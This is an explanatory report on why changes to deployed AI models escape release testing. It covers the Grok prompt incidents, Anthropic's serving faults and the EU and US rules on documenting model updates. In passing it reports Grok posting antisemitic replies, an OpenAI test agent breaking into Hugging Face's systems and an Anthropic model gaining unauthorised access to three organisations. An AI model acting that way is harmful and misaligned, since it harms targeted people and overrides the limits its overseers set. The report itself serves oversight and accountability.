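OpenAI used a system prompt edit as an emergency repair because it is quick and doesn't change the weights. For the same reasons, a prompt edit can easily break a model. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X, so its failures were easy to see.

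At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt on X so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI called the edit unauthorized and reversed it.

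xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat quoted, whoever made the edit had got around it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out, so this was the second time in about three months that an edit had reached the public without approval. Even a proper review might not have been enough. In a code review, a colleague reads a change before it takes effect, and nobody necessarily runs the model to see how its answers differ.

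xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to prevent employees from editing them without review. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publication let outsiders read instructions that most companies keep private. Newsday found that one of them told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

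The second failure came less than two months later, on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases unprompted. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that morning that xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions to have it assume that media viewpoints were biased. But xAI traced the failure to a different change. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update to code that feeds into Grok, made at about 11 PM on July 7, had brought back a set of old instructions.

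To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time and compare the results. They identified three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The other two instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Under these instructions, Grok prioritized agreeing with earlier posts in a thread over following its own values. If a thread already contained hate speech, Grok tended to add more.

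The three lines contain no request for antisemitism, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. A test of single harmful requests might also have missed the effect, because the replies depended on what other people had already posted. To catch it, xAI would have needed to test Grok on whole threads, including some full of hateful posts, using the live system's instructions.

xAI says it also tests the complete system once it has connected a new model to Grok's account on X, and checks the system prompt against the range of people who post there. But the July change was to the code around the model. xAI's staff noticed the problem in Grok's live answers on the morning of July 8, so if the new code was tested, the test missed the problem. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 PM, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI began to investigate.

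Publishing the prompts had not prevented this. The code had added instructions that xAI thought it had retired, and a published prompt helps outsiders only if the running system sends the model the same text. xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system and published the new prompt. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), a group of US lawmakers asked the company which of the checks promised in May it had put in place.

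xAI went on using prompt edits to repair behaviour after release. Its new model, Grok 4, had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering some questions, and had also picked up "Hitler" as its surname from the web. Willison (2025) followed the fixes on GitHub in mid-July. One new line told Grok 4 to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and another told it not to trust outside sources about its identity. xAI later had to add a few words to the second one. For someone following the product, these public edits were more useful than a model card written at launch, because they showed exactly what had changed and when.

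### Three faults in the servers that ran Claude

A model can also get worse when its weights and instructions stay the same. In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving poorer answers. Anthropic found it hard to tell these complaints from the usual feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on September 17, traced the trouble to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

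From August 5, one fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. The fault affected at most 0.18% of requests made through Amazon's cloud service.

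The figures of 0.8% of requests and 30% of Claude Code users are compatible. Even at the original rate, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, if each request were independent. In practice the misrouted requests clustered, so some users had normal service while others were affected repeatedly.

Another fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that used Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then choosing one. The faulty servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or obvious mistakes in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

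The last fault also affected the choice of tokens, and was the hardest to diagnose. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. In December 2024 its engineers discovered that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list, because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and gave different results for which token ranked first. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in which the approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that this bug had affected Haiku 3.5, and thought it might also have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests.

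This bug depended on conditions unrelated to the prompt, such as how many requests a server was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An engineer who reran a failed example might well have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, had engineers try the system by hand, and released changes to a small group of users before everyone else. It gave several reasons why these checks had not been enough. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a model that occasionally produces a bad token can still complete a benchmark task. The evaluations were noisy, the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with what seemed an ordinary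 change to traffic.

A test can also miss a routing fault that affects few requests, because the overall score barely changes. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right kind of server and 70% on the wrong kind (both figures are invented). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong kind, the overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points, too little to notice on a 1,000-question test with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. At 16%, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which such a test could detect. But Anthropic would have had to run it while the rate was that high, and send the questions through the same routing as customers' requests.

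A check made when a server first loads a model, like the one in *The Frontier Must Grow*, would not have solved this, because the routing fault became 20 times as common more than three weeks after it began, and the models had not changed. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system and developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working installation from a broken one. It also added a test for unexpected characters and switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method for finding the most likely tokens.

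The postmortem covers the quality of Claude's answers and includes no safety figures. But a safety test run only on healthy servers would also have missed problems on the faulty ones.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's promises did not prevent a similar episode the next spring. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026), the company again traced several weeks of confusing complaints to three causes. This time the causes were changes to Claude Code and related products, which did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API.

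On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, because long pauses sometimes made the program seem frozen. In the company's tests, the change had made answers slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the drop in intelligence, and it reversed the change on April 7 after they objected.

The second change was meant to save money for people who came back to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it keep doing so at every later step. Claude carried on working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions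 that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested public versions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change was most like the Grok cases. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, so the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing showed no regression, and the company shipped the line on April 16. When users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one by one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on April 20.

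A sentence about length in Claude Code's system prompt had made the model worse at programming. Anthropic ran the right test within days, so the test either already existed or was quick to assemble. The company promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. Any change that might reduce intelligence would also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, because internal versions had behaved differently.

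### Shorter testing and earlier snapshots

In all these cases the developer had at least some chance to test before release. Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers much less time than before. Cristina Criddle's article, reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025), drew on eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model due in April 2025.

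One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. This is the article's best argument for longer testing, because it suggests that some problems take time to find however many automated tests a company runs. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly through automation, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can repeat known tests faster, but it is less clear that it can replace an expert who spends weeks looking for new problems.

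METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a similar experience with o3. It tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software to help the model act, according to its statement in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so a rushed test of dangerous abilities is likely to make a model look safer than it is.

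OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models on specialized material, such as virology, to find out how much a determined person could get from them. According to Criddle's sources, it had done so only to a limited extent, and with an older, less capable model. They also objected that OpenAI ran some safety tests on earlier snapshots of a model, known as checkpoints, and then kept improving the model before release. A former member of its technical staff called this "bad practice". OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

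OpenAI's documents confirm that it had tested earlier snapshots. In the o3-mini system card of January 31, 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported running two human tests of persuasion on a "near-final" checkpoint, along with the external red teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke harmful answers. It ran all other tests on the launched model. The two versions shared a base model, but the launched one had "small incremental post training improvements". OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

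The tests run on the older snapshot were those that needed people. One was an online contest run by the company Gray Swan, in which members of the public tried to jailbreak the model. It started on January 4, almost four weeks before the card appeared. Participants succeeded in 3.6% of attempts, compared with 4.0% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for o1. A developer can rerun an automated test on a new snapshot overnight, but a contest takes weeks to organize. Developers are therefore least likely to repeat the most open-ended tests, in which people can find failures that nobody had planned for.

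The two o3-mini snapshots may have been "basically identical." But the post-training changes in the GPT-4o update had also looked small and beneficial, and Qi and colleagues had shown that training a model on harmless data for a single pass could seriously weaken its refusals. OpenAI could support such a claim by running its automated safety tests on both snapshots and publishing the number of negative flips between them. Few flips would be decent evidence that the human tests still applied.

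The difference was larger for o3 itself. OpenAI demonstrated one version in December 2024 and released another in April 2025, which performed less well on tests of ability, not safety, than the first results had suggested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimized the released version for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark scores might differ, BusinessGhana reported.

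### Four kinds of miss

These failures got past the release gate in four different ways, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Kind of miss | Clearest cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The suite did not cover the behaviour | GPT-4o's sycophancy; the length limits in Claude Code | Broader tests, including long and realistic conversations |
| Decision-makers overruled a warning | The expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o | A rule, written in advance, for when such doubts stop a launch |
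| The change skipped the gate | Grok's prompt in May 2025 | Technical controls that keep an untested change from reaching users |
| The tested model differed from the one users got | o3-mini's near-final checkpoint; Claude's misrouted requests | Tests on the final snapshot and on the live system |

The GPT-4o update belongs in two rows, which is partly why it became the best-known example. A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem, but OpenAI could also have stopped the launch without one. Grok's July failure is harder to classify. Either nobody tested the new code before release, or the tests did not include the kind of thread that would have exposed the problem.

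Adding more benchmarks helps only with changes that were tested and passed, and only if someone thinks of the problem behaviour beforehand. Deployment simulation, a 2026 method in which a candidate model answers real past conversations, is meant to reduce the need to predict the behaviour. It would not have prevented the untested edit to Grok's prompt, which someone made at 3:15 a.m.

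## 2025 and 2026: Missing model cards and the first laws on keeping them current

OpenAI described the GPT-4o update of April 2025 too vaguely for users to tell what had changed. That spring, Google and OpenAI each released a new model without a model card. No law yet required one, but both companies had made public promises. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) traces these promises to a White House meeting in July 2023, where leading developers pledged to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

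### Four models and the reasons for their missing cards

| Model | Released | Card | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | April 16, about three weeks later | The model was still experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, six weeks later | None comparable |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None of its own, though GPT-5.4 Thinking had one | For earlier Pro models, the same underlying model |

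Google promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. On April 2, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested it before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. The card Google later published was six pages long. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, found its safety information "meager", and that Google called any suggestion that it had broken a commitment "inaccurate".

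The experimental label is a weak reason to delay documentation, because the public was already using the model. The 2023 pledge, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, makes no exception for previews. It also sets no deadline, so Google could argue that publishing late still met the pledge. But Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, notes that the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". Under Google's rule, the company would never have to publish a full technical report for such a model.

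Google's first *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also left out the dangerous-capability tests, which Google promised to cover soon in a separate report. Google's safety framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and much lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Google had expected Gemini 2.5 to stay below the critical levels, based on Gemini 2.0's scores. It did, but it reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Outsiders deciding how far to trust the model would have wanted to know that at launch.

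Google disclosed the alert in a later version of the card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) as updated on May 9. This version is also a fairly good example of how to document a changed model, because it gives results for the March release and a May update side by side and shows which tests Google repeated. For the May model, Google reran its automated content tests, its child safety assessment and some of its cybersecurity challenges. The May model solved 22 of 48 challenges in one cybersecurity test, compared with 21 for the March model. Google did not rerun the tests for biological and chemical weapons, AI research or deception, and relied on the March results.

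The May card compares both the March and May versions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model, so readers must subtract one column from the other to see whether the update made anything worse. Across several languages, the March version cut rule violations by 2.14 percentage points relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the May version by 1.87. The May version was therefore about a quarter of a point worse than the March version. This difference may be noise, but the card's colour coding doesn't show it because it marks only regressions against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

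OpenAI never planned a card for GPT-4.1. Its spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). That was a reasonable description of the model's ability. Google's May card lists GPT-4.1 at 66.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 83.3% for o3, which OpenAI released the same week. The 2023 pledge probably did not apply to GPT-4.1, because it covered only models beyond the state of the art.

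A less capable model can still be less safe. A month after GPT-4.1 launched, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported its safety scores. The model resisted 96% of jailbreak prompts collected from people, but scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had advertised that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. Companies had been building on GPT-4.1 since April, partly because of its gains in programming, and they needed the jailbreak scores whether or not the model was at the frontier.

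xAI released Grok 4 the day after the "MechaHitler" posts and was soon repairing it through the public system prompt, but did not publish a card until August 20.

### Is a slower setting a new model?

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day as GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers only the Thinking model. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out that the Pro version was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work, including biological research. They had found the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model they had meant to test. The score was surprisingly high, and they could find no published safety results to compare it with.

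The post was corrected after readers pointed out that the practice was older than first thought. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in 2025, it referred users to the o3 card because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model". OpenAI gave no explicit reason for GPT-5.4 Pro, but the same one presumably applies. The Pro versions probably run the ordinary model several times in parallel and pick or combine the best answers.

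A decent argument for this is that the weights are the same, and an outsider could approximate the Pro version by sending a question to the ordinary model many times and having a model choose the best reply. If the ordinary model is safe even against someone who does that, the Pro version should be too. But this assumes that OpenAI's tests of the ordinary model allowed for that many attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard laboratory problem 20% of the time (an invented figure). With eight independent attempts and a perfect way of recognising a correct answer, the success rate is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A test based on single attempts would badly understate what the Pro version could do.

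OpenAI had accepted this objection before. The GPT-5 system card treated most results for the ordinary thinking model as good evidence about the Pro version and did not repeat the tests. It made an exception for biology, where the ordinary model was close to OpenAI's threshold for high risk and parallel attempts could have pushed the score higher. Independent capability results for GPT-5.4 Pro were good enough to justify the same care. It led on several tests of office work, browsing and programming, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google’s Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. Mahajan and the co-author thought it very unlikely that the release was catastrophically dangerous, mainly because OpenAI's filters also protect the Pro version. OpenAI may also have run tests that it did not publish. A few lines in the Thinking card, giving the Pro results on the riskiest subjects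 or the reason for skipping them, would have answered most of the objection.

### Counting what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their data, models and users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose a great deal if it wants to, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall in the average comes from harder questions and from companies new to the index, so it does not prove that the same companies became more secretive.

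Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a 2026 project, turns developers' documentation for 28 models from nine companies into trading cards, so that readers can compare safety evidence and find gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the models, and Google for only two. GPT-6 Astra's entry lists about 28,000 words of documentation. The collection helps readers judge what documentation contains, but it is a poor guide to how often companies release models without any, because it starts from models that have it. Measuring that would require a list of every release, including Pro versions and unannounced updates.

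### What EU law requires when a model changes

The European Union's AI Act turned some of these promises into legal duties. Since August 2, 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to prepare technical documentation and keep it up to date. They must give one version to businesses that build on the model and another to regulators on request, but they do not have to publish either. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

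The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer builds from a large pre-training run as the same model, whether before or after release. The model's life begins with that run, and the developer has to keep the documentation current throughout. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

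The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2, 2025. If a 2026 update of such a model legally counts as the same model, its developer could argue that the 2027 deadline applies to the update too.

The Act is short on detail about updates. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and most of the leading developers have signed. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to models with systemic risk. Before releasing one, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that would stop being true. The signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something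 has "materially undermined" this justification. The Code gives examples:

- One of the conditions named in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through more post-training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
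- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

The phrase "more computation per answer" describes GPT-5.4 Pro well. Under the Code, a developer could not dismiss such a version just because the weights were the same, but it could still conclude that the change was not material.

If the developer changes the model on purpose, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. If something else triggers the update, such as an incident, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The developer must send the new report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it sends a shorter interim report at once. Every update needs a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why.

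For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. The Code allows three exceptions: the model has not changed since the last report, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Signatories must keep detailed documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. The Code does not clearly require them to keep every superseded version of that documentation, but a careful developer would, because someone investigating an old incident needs to know what the company believed at the time.

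The public sees much less because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Separately, developers now attach change logs to their public system cards. These logs can be more or less detailed than the report the AI Office receives.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

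A developer that releases a smaller and cheaper version of a model it has already assessed may learn little from a second full assessment. The Code therefore lets it compare the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the full process with acceptable results, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

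For each risk, the developer then has to show three things about the new model:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
- No known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

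The developer of a model that qualifies for every risk does not have to make the six-monthly updates, publish a summary or arrange outside evaluations. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

In this comparison, unlike in an ordinary benchmark, a higher score counts against the new model. That makes sense for risks such as help with biological weapons, where the danger grows with ability. It works less well for refusals, because ability benchmarks might not reveal the kind of damage Qi and colleagues found. The third condition covers this in principle, but only for differences the developer knows about. A developer that relies on the exemption should at least rerun its refusal and jailbreak tests.

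Most flagship updates will not qualify, because developers release them to raise scores. Minor increases that add no material risk do not count under the Code, and a developer might describe each update in a series that way. The requirement that a reference model has completed the full process should limit this. A model that skipped parts of the process probably cannot be the reference for the next one, which would prevent small increases from accumulating over successive updates. Models from before July 2025 are the exception, because they can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment.

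### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, must cover basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played.

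SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A company could therefore choose a test based on training compute, benchmark gains or its own judgment. This flexibility is sensible to a degree, since one number could hardly suit every kind of update, but it also lets a company choose a test that its routine updates never meet. The main check is that outsiders can compare the published test with what the company does. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

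New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, the law follows California's approach, including the trigger for new and substantially modified models. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. In Congress, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

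### A monthly refresh

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and sells its most capable model in both Europe and California. The model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so every regime covers it. Each month, the company redoes some of the post-training and replaces the deployed version. In March the refresh changes only tone and formatting. In April it raises the model's success rate on hacking tasks from 30% to 45%. (The company and figures are invented.)

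| Duty | March: tone and formatting | April: better at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical documentation | Update it | Update it |
| Quick evaluations under the Code | Run them if the company's framework sets a trigger here | Same |
| Full assessment and new Model Report | Not needed if the old justification still holds | Finish both before release |
| Report to the AI Office | Include the change in the next six-monthly update | Send within five business days of approval |
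| California transparency report | Probably not needed | Probably needed, depending on the company's own test |
| New York report | Not before 2027 | Not before 2027 |

The company must test every refresh to know which column it is in. The Code lets each signatory set the timing of the quick evaluations in its own framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code and SB 53, proposes running them after every phase of post-training and whenever effective compute doubles. A company that adopted this rule would test both refreshes and notice the jump in April, which it might miss if it tested only on a fixed schedule.

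April's refresh would also strain the monthly schedule. The Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about a month, for most evaluations of systemic risk. The company can reuse earlier results that still apply, so it might repeat only the cyber tests. Even so, it could make a material change every month and give each one the suggested testing time only if it tested one version while training the next.

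The six-monthly update covers slower changes. If each monthly refresh raised the hacking score by two points, the company could reasonably call each change immaterial, but the score would rise 12 points in six months. The exception for unchanged models would not apply, because it requires that abilities and tendencies "have not changed" and has no materiality threshold. The company also could not keep delaying the report by promising a better version next month. If the next refresh counts as a new model, it needs its own report before release. Otherwise, there is no replacement to wait for.

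A behavioural regression might still fall outside the Code's risk requirements. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. GPT-4o's sycophancy does not fit neatly under any of them. The Code lists public mental health among the further subjects a developer should consider, so a similar regression could count, but only if the developer had already identified that risk. The developer would have to update its ordinary technical documentation either way, though the public might never see it.

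### The case against fixed intervals

The industry objected to regular reports while the Code was still in draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* argues that six-monthly reports on whether a company's safety framework is adequate, and whether the company follows it, "are not risk-based" and would take safety engineers away from their work to write redundant documents. It asks for updates only after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the German government in February 2025, according to the entry in Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). Twelve trade associations later complained that the third draft was also too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

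Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six so that teams could test more thoroughly, which gives this objection some support. Safety specialists are scarce, and writing a report that repeats the last one wastes their time.

However, a rule based only on major shifts depends on the developer noticing the shift and admitting that it is major. In 2025, OpenAI thought the GPT-4o update was subtle, and Anthropic took weeks to recognise that Claude's answers had got worse. With a fixed review date, someone has to look again even when nothing seems wrong. The review also catches changes outside the model, such as a new way of getting dangerous answers out of it, which no test at release could have covered.

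The final Code addresses much of the objection. It requires a review of the safety framework every 12 months and limits the six-monthly Model Reports to the most capable models, with exceptions for those that have not changed. Those exceptions strengthen the argument for keeping the six-month interval. But the seven OpenAI models in Free Systems' set from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra came out about seven weeks apart on average, so for most flagship models the assessment before release matters more than the six-monthly report.

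### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It still prefers to start with technical talks, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A separate law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the August 2 date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

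The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish blog post, reports that more than 30 companies received them. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had avoided voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

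In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office judged the documents both developers had volunteered insufficient and asked them for more information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The enforcement steps reported so far are requests of this kind, and it is too early to say whether the Commission would fine a company for an out-of-date report.

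Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, traces the difficulty to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. OpenAI's agent was running on an unreleased model. American state laws have a similar limit, since their main disclosure duties begin at deployment.

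The Commission's own guidelines may let it treat an unreleased version as part of a model already on sale if both come from the same pre-training run. It could then require the developer to assess the risks. The Commission can't make this argument for a version from an entirely new run.

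## Early 2026: Release gates at companies that build on other firms' models

The EU and American laws put most of their duties on the company that trains a model. Many more companies use a supplier's model through an API. They send it each customer's question, along with their own instructions, documents and tools, and pass on the answer. The supplier can change the model at any time and doesn't test it with the company's prompts, tools or data, so a model can pass the supplier's release gate and still break the product. In 2026 researchers and engineers published several designs for gates that these companies could run themselves.

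### Changes under a fixed name

The best evidence on how often rented models change without notice comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), which tracked 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, with its log probabilities, the scores from which a model picks its next token. These scores vary between requests, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the usual variation. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year.

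They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and customers might expect to stay the same. When the team asked about some of the earlier changes, the hosting companies Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. The team found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years. By the same reasoning as the 3/n formula, the true rate could still be as high as 3/6.9, or about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. On Microsoft's Azure, which also sells OpenAI's models, the team found two changes on four endpoints, at least one of them to GPT-4o.

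This method can signal that something has changed, but it can't show whether the cause was new weights or new server software, or whether the change was harmless or for the worse. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's ordinary output. It uses prompts on which a model has two almost equally probable first tokens. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts the token varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one token more probable, and the variation stops. Daily checks on 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched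 a public notice from the host Together AI, which on January 29 had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

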